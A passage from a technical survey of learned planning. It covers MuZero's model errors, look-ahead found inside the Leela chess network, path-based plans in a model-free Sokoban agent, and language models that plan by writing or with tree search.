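Measurements over 500 games from the end of training showed the same pattern as the pictures. Errors in the latent states, policies and values generally grew with the number of steps, but less in board games than in Atari. They didn't grow indefinitely, and in Breakout and Ms. Pacman they levelled off after about 100 steps. Errors were larger in games from early in training, which the current agent would no longer play. This is similar to what He and colleagues found for unlikely moves.

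Some nodes in the search tree match no real position because they lie past the end of the game. Near the end of a Gomoku game, these nodes can make up much of the tree, and their share grows with the search budget. To test whether they distort the search, Guei and colleagues ran the dynamics network g for 100 steps past the end of 500 games. The value estimates stayed accurate for about the first ten steps.

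### Averaging over wrong values

MuZero's search computes each move's Q by averaging the values found below it, so Q doesn't depend on any single predicted value. Errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2 cancel out in the average, but if all four estimates are 0.2 too high, the average is also 0.2 too high.

Guei and colleagues measured which case applies by comparing the average value of 1, 15 or 30 successive imagined states with the average for the real positions. In Go and Gomoku, the average tree depth is 1 with 1 simulation, 15 with 400 and 30 with more than 10,000. An ordinary search of 400 simulations therefore looks about three times as far ahead as the model is unrolled in training. In Pong, 50 simulations are enough to reach a depth of 15.

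In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 states gave much smaller errors than using one, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In Gomoku the errors levelled off at about 0.2. In Pong averaging made no difference, which suggests that the errors were all in the same direction. Such a bias does no harm if it affects every move equally.

Guei and colleagues conclude that planning corrects the model's errors. They add a proof sketch that a search still converges on the best move if the average error goes to zero, but the sketch assumes that the errors cancel out, which is what it needs to explain. The measurements also follow moves from real games, where the model is most accurate, while a search has to evaluate many moves that nobody played. The measurements treat the network's own estimate for the real position as correct, so they can't detect a mistake that the network makes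 about both the real and the imagined position.

Playing strength is a more direct test. More simulations made the agents stronger in Go and Gomoku. Pong scores stayed the same because the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search used thousands of simulations. Averaging can therefore offset a lot of model error in board games, but only up to a point in games where the model is weaker.

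### What the decoder adds

The decoder's loss also trains h and g, so it may make the latent states easier to decode than an ordinary MuZero's. Tests by Guei and colleagues suggest that this effect is large in Breakout. When they gave the decoder's loss a weight of 1 or 15, the decoded screens were mostly wrong, and at 25 or more they were much better. Adding a consistency loss made them clearer still. Yet the agents' scores showed no clear trend, staying between about 331 and 384 points. Agents of similar strength can therefore have latent states that decode well or badly, so decoding quality is a poor indicator of how well an agent plans. In Go, the decoded boards were clear at every weight they tried, apart from a few misplaced stones at the lowest weights.

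An object's absence from a decoded screen is also weak evidence that the hidden state doesn't encode it. The decoded Breakout screens lacked the ball even before g had run, but the agent averaged 359 points a game, which would be very hard without tracking the ball. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out probably adds little to the decoder's error.

Freezing the agent before training the decoder prevents the decoder's loss from changing the latent states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) did this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, using small networks called probes to estimate physical quantities such as position and speed from a frozen latent state. But probes applied to encodings of real observations can miss errors in the dynamics. In a demonstration with a simulated cart and pole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact current state and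 added noise to its predicted transitions. The planner's reward fell, even though the probes still recovered the state perfectly.

Comparing a decoded node with the real position, as Guei and colleagues did, catches such errors. A match shows that the latent state contains enough information to reconstruct the position, but not that f uses this information to compute the value or the policy.

### Newer agents and longer predictions

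Several recent agents are explicitly trained to make imagined states match encoded ones. For example, TD-MPC2, a relative of MuZero for continuous control, learns rewards and values and also trains each predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next observation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested how well this works over longer horizons. They measured latent rollout consistency, the percentage of variation in the encoded states that the imagined states predict correctly.

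On CartPole, TD-MPC2 scored 97% after ten steps and 83% after thirty when it received the exact physical state. When it learned from images, it scored only 30% after ten steps but could still solve the task. LeWM learns to predict latent states without using rewards. From images, it scored 97% after ten steps but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 from exact states.

Much of the difference may come from the value function. TD-MPC2 has learned to estimate the return beyond its short planning horizon, while LeWM has to plan the whole swing-up with its model. TD-MPC2's low score also exaggerates its problem, because the test used random actions, which the agent would rarely take, and the measure counts every difference between latent states, including those that don't change the value.

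In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) translated TD-MPC2's imagined states into observations of a swinging pendulum and compared them with a simulator. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the error is as large as the pendulum's actual movement. They trained 35 agents in seven configurations. The table also gives scores for a simple program that looks up the most similar stored state.

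| Steps ahead | TD-MPC2, standard configuration | Lookup program |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 25 | −0.01 | below 0 |

At ten steps, TD-MPC2 clearly beat the lookup program in six of the seven configurations. At 25 steps, it did not clearly beat predicting no movement in any of them. Unrolling the model for five steps in training instead of one raised the 25-step score from −0.42 to 0.07, which is still not good.

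The agent in *VIGOR* (2026), which also trains for latent consistency, learned with planning horizons of five and ten steps, but more slowly than with three. Another approach is to track the model's uncertainty, as Infoprop-Dyna does in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its 100-step predictions of a simulated hopping robot stayed consistent, while those of an older method that didn't account for uncertainty spread widely. Infoprop-Dyna doesn't use a MuZero model, though, and MuZero's search has no comparable measure of uncertainty.

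Francisco and colleagues also tested whether TD-MPC2's latent states behave like physical states when altered. They changed part of a latent state to represent a different motion of the pendulum, then compared the change in the model's predictions with the change in the simulator. A model that predicted no change would have a relative error of 1. The standard configuration had an error of 1.00 after five steps, 1.61 after ten and 2.09 after 25, so at ten and 25 steps it did worse than predicting no change. The method assumes that a linear formula can translate latent states into observations, and part of the error may come from that translation.

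## Evidence of look-ahead inside the network

Decoding MuZero's search tree shows which futures it simulated. An agent that plays from its policy prior builds no tree, so researchers have looked for learned look-ahead by reading and changing the activations inside trained networks. Much of this work concerns two systems, the chess network Leela and a Sokoban agent trained with model-free reinforcement learning. Neither is a MuZero agent, but Leela's network comes close because it learned its policy from the visit counts of tree searches, as MuZero's does.

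### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network without its search. This version is a transformer with 109 million parameters and, like Chessformer, has 15 layers and one token per square. At the end, it computes each move's score from only the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

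They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. They count each player's move separately, so the third move is the solver's second. They dropped every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough for those. They also dropped those that the full network got wrong, because the known line would be a poor guide to what it had computed. That left 22,500 puzzles.

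In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of g6.

### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching tests this directly. The experimenter runs the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece moved. A third run uses the original board but swaps in one square's activations at one layer from the altered run. If the right move loses probability, that square held information the network needed. Jenner and colleagues picked alterations that strongly affected the full network but barely affected the weaker one, to target what only the full network can do.

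The effect of patching a square is measured by the drop in the log odds of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)). The altered square had the largest effect in early layers, and the landing square of the first move had the largest in the last layers. In between, the landing square of the third move had a notably large effect. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50% to 37%.

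The opponent's reply showed no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### Attention between present and future moves

In a transformer, squares exchange information through attention heads. Each head gives every pair of squares a weight, which controls how much information one square receives from the other. Leela has 24 heads per layer and 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head, or about 1.5 million across all layers.

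Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger patching effect than any other head. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues then ablated this weight by setting it to zero, which lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 is equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. Ablating the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

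Other heads link squares that one type of piece can legally move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, they would cut the connections out of h4 in the rook heads, so that the network could still represent the rook's move to h4 but not what the rook does there. They ran this test only on puzzles with lines longer than three moves, which leave something to work out after the third. The cut lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while cutting the heads for other pieces had little effect.

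### Reading the third move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third move from Leela's activations. They copied its form from the way L12H12 computes its weights. Given the landing square t of the first move, it scores each square y as a candidate for the third:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

Here h_y and h_t are the activations on the two squares, and U, V and c are the probe's learned parameters. After layer 12, the probe predicted the correct square in 92% of the puzzles. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was correct in only 15%, so most of the probe's accuracy came from what the network had learned in training.

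As with the decoded boards, a high score shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. The third move might only correlate with something else the network represents, such as an exposed king. The patching and ablation results reduce this doubt considerably, since interfering with the same squares changes the move. But the network could still have learned a pattern that links a knight sacrifice on g6 directly to a rook on h4, without step-by-step calculation.

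The selection of puzzles also limits the result. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, because so many of the selected puzzles begin with a sacrifice. The effects were weaker in the selected puzzles where the reply lands on a different square. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some complicated positions, and a selected sample is enough to support that claim. How often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games remains an open question.

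### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of the best line. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles, though the effect varied widely between groups. For the seventh move, probe accuracy was low but above that of a random network. Seven moves, four of them the solver's, seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

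L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move. It responded most when the opponent had just captured on the square where the solver had moved, whether this happened early or late in the line. The network therefore appears to reuse one mechanism at several points in the line, which would be harder to explain if it had memorised a separate pattern for each. Still, Cruz concludes that the tests can't show whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

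### Whether the network compares rival lines

A search has to compare alternative lines rather than follow just one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela does this, but Cruz did, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves. Leela played each move with a probability of about one half. Disturbing the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other.

Some of that effect would occur even if the network made no internal comparison, because the output probabilities must sum to one and lowering one move's score therefore raises the other's probability. The experiment still shows that the network had information about the later moves of both lines.

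Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found the same separation in a newer Leela network. They trained replacement layers that break its computation into sparse features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". They then listed the 100 most influential features for each of the two most probable moves. On average, the two lists shared 7% of their combined features. When the network clearly preferred one move, the lists shared only 1.6%, and features affected others on their own list far more than those on the other list.

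So the network seems to work out its candidate moves in parallel and compare them mainly by their final scores, which resembles part of what a tree search does. MuZero's search also shifts to other lines when one turns out badly, but neither study shows Leela's network doing that within a forward pass.

### The move preferred at each layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked what the Leela network studied by Jenner and colleagues would play if it stopped at an intermediate layer. They used the logit lens, which feeds that layer's activations into the output head. To adapt it to Leela, they switched off the attention and feed-forward parts of all later layers but kept the rescaling steps between them.

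This produced 16 players, which played a tournament from 200 openings, with each player taking both colours. Every player chose its most probable move. The layers are numbered 0 to 14.

| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes from there to layer 10, and then rises by almost 1,200 points over the last four layers. This last rise begins close to where L12H12 moves information from the third move to the first. That is consistent with look-ahead contributing to the rise, though the last layers also do many other things.

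Patching shows that layer 10 already holds important information about the third move, although the logit lens rating there is only 1,082. This information is on the third move's landing square, where the output head can't use it to score the first move. The logit lens measures only what the output head can already use, which may be much less than the network has computed.

Later layers do not necessarily handle later moves. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, tested Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes their rating as an input. For moves that attack king and queen at once, raising this input from 700 to 2,500 with all weights fixed increased the average depth of the influential attention heads by 0.5 to 0.9 layers. Longer mating puzzles did not show a clearly larger shift, as they should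 if longer calculations needed later layers. After subtracting the shift for the best other move in the same position, Litman found shifts of 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error.

### Solutions found and then overridden

Leela's middle layers sometimes rank the winning move first in a puzzle that the full network gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues call these puzzles "forgotten". They applied the filters of Jenner and colleagues but kept the puzzles that an earlier layer solved and the final output missed. They also required the full network to assign more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the preceding moves had been played. This yielded 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

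Luck can't be the main explanation for the forgotten puzzles, although with so many intermediate layers, a few will find the right move by chance. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step displaced it. The puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead. The third move's landing square had an outsized effect, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, zeroing the single L12H12 weight cut the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

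The moves that replaced the solutions have something in common. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network instead played a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues measured this tendency with terms from an old, handwritten evaluation function of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. For a term c and a policy π, they computed

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)], with the sum over all legal moves m

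where s is the current position and s_m is the position after the move. This is the change in c that the policy would produce on average. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats or exposed the enemy king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in the newer network. In one position White could mate at once with the queen, but the network gave this move only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, raised the mating move to 91.7%. Switching off only the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network had given too much weight to defence.

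#### Steering against caution

To test whether caution causes the override, Sandmann and colleagues used 10,000 positions from ordinary games to find the direction in activation space that most increases the full network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then subtracted a vector in this direction, half as long as a typical activation, from the activations of every square at layer 13.

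Steering raised the network's solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. The steered network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

This is good evidence that caution contributes, but steering does more than restore lost solutions, since it also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Most forgotten puzzles need a sacrifice, so making the network more aggressive would help even if no override existed. In a second, more specific experiment, Sandmann and colleagues steered at layer 2 and tracked the probability of the right move through the network in 240 puzzles that this recovered. The probability hardly changed in the middle layers, and about three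 quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer, where the override normally happens.

The final layer adds about 600 Elo points, and without it the network's top move is right in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves. Cautious play is usually correct in ordinary games, but these puzzles are exceptions.

### How search recovers the discarded moves

The network was trained to imitate search, so it might have learned to prefer cautious moves from the searches themselves. Sandmann and colleagues ruled this out by running Leela's training search on every forgotten puzzle. The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the solution and made it the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. A network that had learned to match these results would have played the right move. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied a preference it had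 learned from other positions.

They then ran the full engine with different search budgets. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which it played the right first move. In the second row, the search takes its prior from the second-to-last layer.

| Source of the prior | 1 node | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
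| Layer before last | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

With one node, the engine plays the prior's top move, so the zero result follows from how the puzzles were chosen. Searching eight nodes corrects more than half of the failures, and searching 2,048 corrects nearly all of them. The override slows the search but rarely stops it from finding the solution.

Leela's value estimates help explain why so little search is enough. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network gives a higher value to the position after the right move than to the one after the move it chose. Comparing these two values would correct the choice, and that takes a search only one move deep. The policy output can't use this comparison, because the network evaluates each resulting position in a separate forward pass. Leela can produce those positions from the exact rules, whereas MuZero would depend on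 its dynamics function g.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent without a model

Leela learned from searches, so it had examples of planning to imitate. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in an agent that had no such examples, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent learned Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy according to the rewards it earns, without a learned model or a tree search.

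The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and carries them from one step to the next. The network runs through its layers three times per move, and each pass is called a tick.

Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They looked for plans in the form of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

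The probes were deliberately simple, with only 160 weights each. For each of the five values of k, a probe multiplies the square's 32 numbers by 32 learned weights and adds the results. They predicted both facts far better than the same kind of probe applied to the visible board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a few mistakes.

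The routes formed over several ticks, growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several grew at once. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way. Over the next ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. This looks like evaluation, but it comes from hand-made levels that Bush and colleagues picked as illustrations, so it is weaker evidence than their measurements.

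#### Changing the plan

A probe may pick up a by-product of the agent's decision instead of the plan behind it. Bush and colleagues tested this by using the probe's weights to write to the memory as well as to read it. To make the agent represent value k on a square, they added the weight vector w_k to the 32 numbers stored there:

g′ = g + w_k

The experiment used levels with a short and a long solution. Each intervention marked the short route as "never" and added an arrow at the start of the long one, and it succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. The experiment covered 200 levels of each type and compared the interventions with random vectors of similar size.

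| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The arrows that the probes decoded afterwards also showed the new plans. This is better evidence against the objection about by-products than a probe score could be.

#### Extra time to think

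Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. With more ticks, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour more closely. This measure doesn't distinguish a good plan from a bad one that the agent sticks to, so the number of levels solved is a useful second check. Across checkpoints from the first 50 million steps of training, the more accurately the probes decoded the agent's plans, the more additional levels it solved when given thinking time. Both could simply have improved with training, but the link is what one would expect if the agent used the extra ticks to plan.

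In their controlled study of MuZero, Hamrick and colleagues took the prior's 85% success rate in Sokoban as a sign that the task may need little sophisticated reasoning. The DRC agent complicates that conclusion because it shows that a network can solve Sokoban without an outside search by planning internally. It is unknown whether MuZero's prior also planned internally in their experiments.

### How the Sokoban agent builds a plan

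In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. They could read the plan without a probe. Each layer's output has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. In many channels, a high number on a square means a box or the agent will move from there in one particular direction.

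They classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels of this kind. To test this classification, they erased what a channel had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current board alone. Doing this to all the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

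The plan grows through convolution kernels, small grids of weights that compute each square's new value from its neighbours.

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the agent, and activate a few squares next to them.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these fragments by activating the next square in the same direction, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker kernels add turns, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
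3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the path. The extension kernels then carry the negative values back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over. This works as a form of backtracking.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes appeared after the first tick, and the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. So the agent holds alternatives and chooses between them as it computes. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz could show this for Leela.

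Unlike MuZero's search, the Sokoban agent also represents all its routes on a single map, with no separate latent state for each imagined position. Its values don't seem to reflect the number of steps either, although every step carries a 0.1-point penalty in training. The agent prefers short routes because a short route connects a box to a target first.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that changing the agent's plan through the path channels altered its actions more often than changing it through probes. For plans about a box, they got the agent to take a different action in 86.3% of attempts through the channels and 82.5% through probes. For plans about the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the gap to the weight that probes also give to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

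The researchers regard the agent as a small example of a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The mechanism supports this view for Sokoban, but it depends heavily on the grid, where a plan can be a path drawn on the board, so it doesn't carry over easily to chess.

### Depth that grows with time

Unlike Leela, the Sokoban agent carries its memory from one move to the next, an advantage that matters for any comparison with MuZero. It runs three layers three times per move, or nine layers in sequence, so after five idle steps its sixth move can draw on a chain of 54 layers. Taufeeque and colleagues cite a 4.7% increase in the solve rate when the network receives the first observation ten times before acting.

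Leela's policy network uses the same 15 layers for every position, easy or hard. MuZero's prior also has a fixed depth, and it starts again from the observations at each move, so it can't continue an unfinished plan from the previous move.

Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning even in a Sokoban agent that has a residual network with a fixed number of layers, the type of network MuZero uses for board games. Such a network has to finish its plan within those layers, whereas the recurrent agent can extend an unfinished route on the next tick.

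## Language models that plan in one pass, in writing or with an outside search

A language model gets more layers in sequence by writing, much as the Sokoban agent does by standing still before it moves. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and after each token it runs again on everything written so far. Programmers can also put the model inside a tree search, as they do with MuZero's network. A language model can therefore choose a chess move straight away, after written reasoning, or with an outside search.

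### One chess model, three ways of choosing

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tested planning in one pass, in writing and with an outside search in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, called the multi-action-value (MAV) model, on text records of chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position as text, MAV lists legal moves with the predicted chance of winning after each one, then names the move to play. It can also write out the position that a move leads to. It learned the chances of winning from game engines (Stockfish for chess).

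Even without an outside search, MAV needs more than one forward pass because it writes its list of moves and values token by token. A list of 30 moves takes at least 60 passes. Schultz and colleagues shuffled the moves in training so that the model would judge each one independently. The list therefore compares moves without looking ahead to what follows any of them.

In the second mode, an MCTS program calls MAV once per simulation. MAV supplies the values, the legal moves and the next position, so in chess the search needs no game engine. The program computes a prior from MAV's values:

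P(a) = (1 − ε) · exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ) + ε/A

where A is the number of legal moves, τ is a temperature and the sum runs over the k moves with the highest values. Other moves get only ε/A. This prior is the list of values in another form, not a record of earlier searches like MuZero's.

MAV writes its imagined positions as text, which makes this tree much easier to read than MuZero's. It wrote the next position correctly 99.6% of the time on randomly generated boards unlike any in real games, and it made almost no mistakes on positions from chess puzzles. A text board is either right or wrong, so a correct one passes no error to the next step, whereas MuZero's latent states can drift a little with every imagined move.

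Schultz and colleagues rated the players in a separate tournament for each game. On each game's scale, a simple MCTS that plays random moves to the end of the game has a rating of 0.

| Simulations | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MAV alone) | 1,367 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 1,542 | 1,432 | 428 | 1,002 |
| 500 | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
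| 1,000 | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | not tested |
| 2,000 | 1,707 | 1,602 | not tested | not tested |

The first 100 simulations add only 68 points to MAV in chess, compared with 798 in Braun's chess program. Search had less to correct in MAV because MAV alone compares the values of all legal moves, while Braun's network without search plays its policy's top move. Part of the first gain in Connect Four and Hex did not come from search. In those games, MAV alone chose moves by their most likely value instead of their average value, a method that made it 50 points weaker in chess. The Hex search also used a game engine because MAV had too little training in tracking Hex positions.

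MAV's rating, converted to the usual chess scale, rises from 2,923 without search to 3,209 with 2,000 simulations. These ratings are less reliable than the differences between them. The conversion uses engine ratings from fast games, which MAV's search is too slow to play. Also, the searchless player of Ruoss and colleagues gets 2,926 on this scale but got 2,299 in another engine tournament.

In the third mode, the model writes out the search itself, without a separate search program. Schultz and colleagues built small trees with Stockfish's evaluations, wrote them as text in depth-first order, and fine-tuned MAV on them. The prompt sets the depth and breadth. The model writes its usual list, expands the best few moves, evaluates the resulting positions, and carries the values back up the tree by minimax before it outputs a move. In one position, MAV ranked a move to d6 first without search,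 but switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move, after writing out its three best moves one step further.

Playing strength rose with the length of the written tree. The largest tree they tested was four moves wide and two deep, or at most 20 positions below the root, so the experiment doesn't compare writing and outside search at equal budgets. They stopped these games once one side was ahead by the equivalent of 12 pawns, because the model sometimes moved aimlessly in won positions. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions.

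### Tree search for reasoning in words

An engine supplied MAV with the value of every move. Most language tasks have no equivalent, which was one reason DeepSeek gave up on tree search for its reasoning model R1.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version of the model, by having it write 16 solutions to each question and rewarding the correct ones. During training, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its solutions grew longer. It also learned to check its work and try a second approach without being taught to do either.

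DeepSeek had also tried MCTS. The model marked the steps of its reasoning with tags, a search guided by a value model looked for answers, and DeepSeek trained both models on the results before the next round. This is AlphaZero's training loop with reasoning steps in place of moves. But there are exponentially more ways to continue a text than there are moves in a chess position, and when DeepSeek limited the extensions of each node, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train a value model to judge unfinished reasoning. Since the value model guides every step of the search, the searches didn't improve from round to round as AlphaZero's do.

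DeepSeek rejected MCTS for training R1 but still considers it useful when answering questions. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems with a single attempt, and at least one of 64 attempts was right for 90.0%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%, so search could still improve on a single attempt. Extra attempts helped much less when the model didn't reason at length. Voting over 64 attempts raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek attributes this to independent attempts being unable to build on one another.

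Later work has weakened the case against using search in training. *DeepSearch* (2025) put MCTS inside the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, a record for its size, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. Choosing where to branch is still difficult. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (2026) lists methods that branch at random, after a fixed length of text, or where the model is uncertain, and finds that none explores diversely enough.

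Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, found a related fault in the visit counts. Different sentences, unlike different chess moves, may express the same idea. Suppose one approach to a problem appears in nine wordings and another in only one, and all ten branches look equally good. A standard search makes 90% of its visits to the first approach, because each wording gets its own exploration bonus. Zhang and colleagues replaced the counts in the selection rule with learned ones and left the rest of the rule unchanged. With the trained policy held fixed, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 2.71 for one with 4 billion. Using the new counts in training as well gave gains of 4.96 and 4.37 points over standard MCTS.

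These results show that tree search can train small language models, and that some of its earlier weakness came from how people had adapted it to text. They don't show that tree search would have improved R1, which is based on a model with 671 billion parameters. The gains from better counting were also measured against ordinary MCTS, so it remains unclear how much either search adds to long written reasoning.

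Language researchers now use search both to answer questions and to produce training data, according to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026). Hamrick and colleagues separated these two uses in MuZero, but no similar experiment has yet settled which matters more for language models.

### How writing adds layers

R1's long solutions allow a longer chain of computation than a single forward pass does. Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. A result from the last layer can return to the first only through a written token. If a model has L layers, its output after n written tokens can therefore depend on a chain of up to L(1 + n) layers.

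This has the same form as the 16(1 + d) blocks MuZero uses for a prediction d moves below the root. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem on a set of competition problems from 2024. In a model with 60 layers, that would allow a chain of about 528,000 layers, compared with 336 blocks for a MuZero prediction twenty moves deep.

The comparison exaggerates what writing can do, because each written token carries so little information to the next step. In Go, MuZero's g passes 92,416 numbers from one imagined position to the next. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000, or about 17 bits. Attention gives later tokens much more information than that from earlier ones, but each layer can use only what the layers before it have computed. Layer 10, for example, can use the results from earlier tokens only up to the end of layer 9. Attention therefore adds information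 without lengthening the chain of sequential computation.

A search tree also keeps its alternatives side by side, each with a visit count and a value, whereas written reasoning is a single sequence of text. R1 often writes "wait" and starts again, but no rule sends it back to an abandoned idea when the new one goes badly. MAV's written trees do list their alternatives, because the examples it was trained on listed them.

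Counting layers is crude, since one layer may do more work than another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary steps instead. Each step handles at most two numbers, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps in sequence if the additions run in parallel pairs. The opaque serial depth is the longest chain of steps between two points that a person can read. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens. ("Chain of thought" is the usual name for a model's written reasoning.)

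For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, this depth is at most

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the greatest length the model supports. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps, while every written token makes another full pass possible.

Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, shallow circuits of reasonable size can't solve the general problem of planning in a Markov decision process, the formal model behind most reinforcement learning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect a network of limited depth to struggle with extensive planning in one pass. This result concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, so it doesn't rule out a chess network looking a few moves ahead.

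### Longer chains that nobody can read

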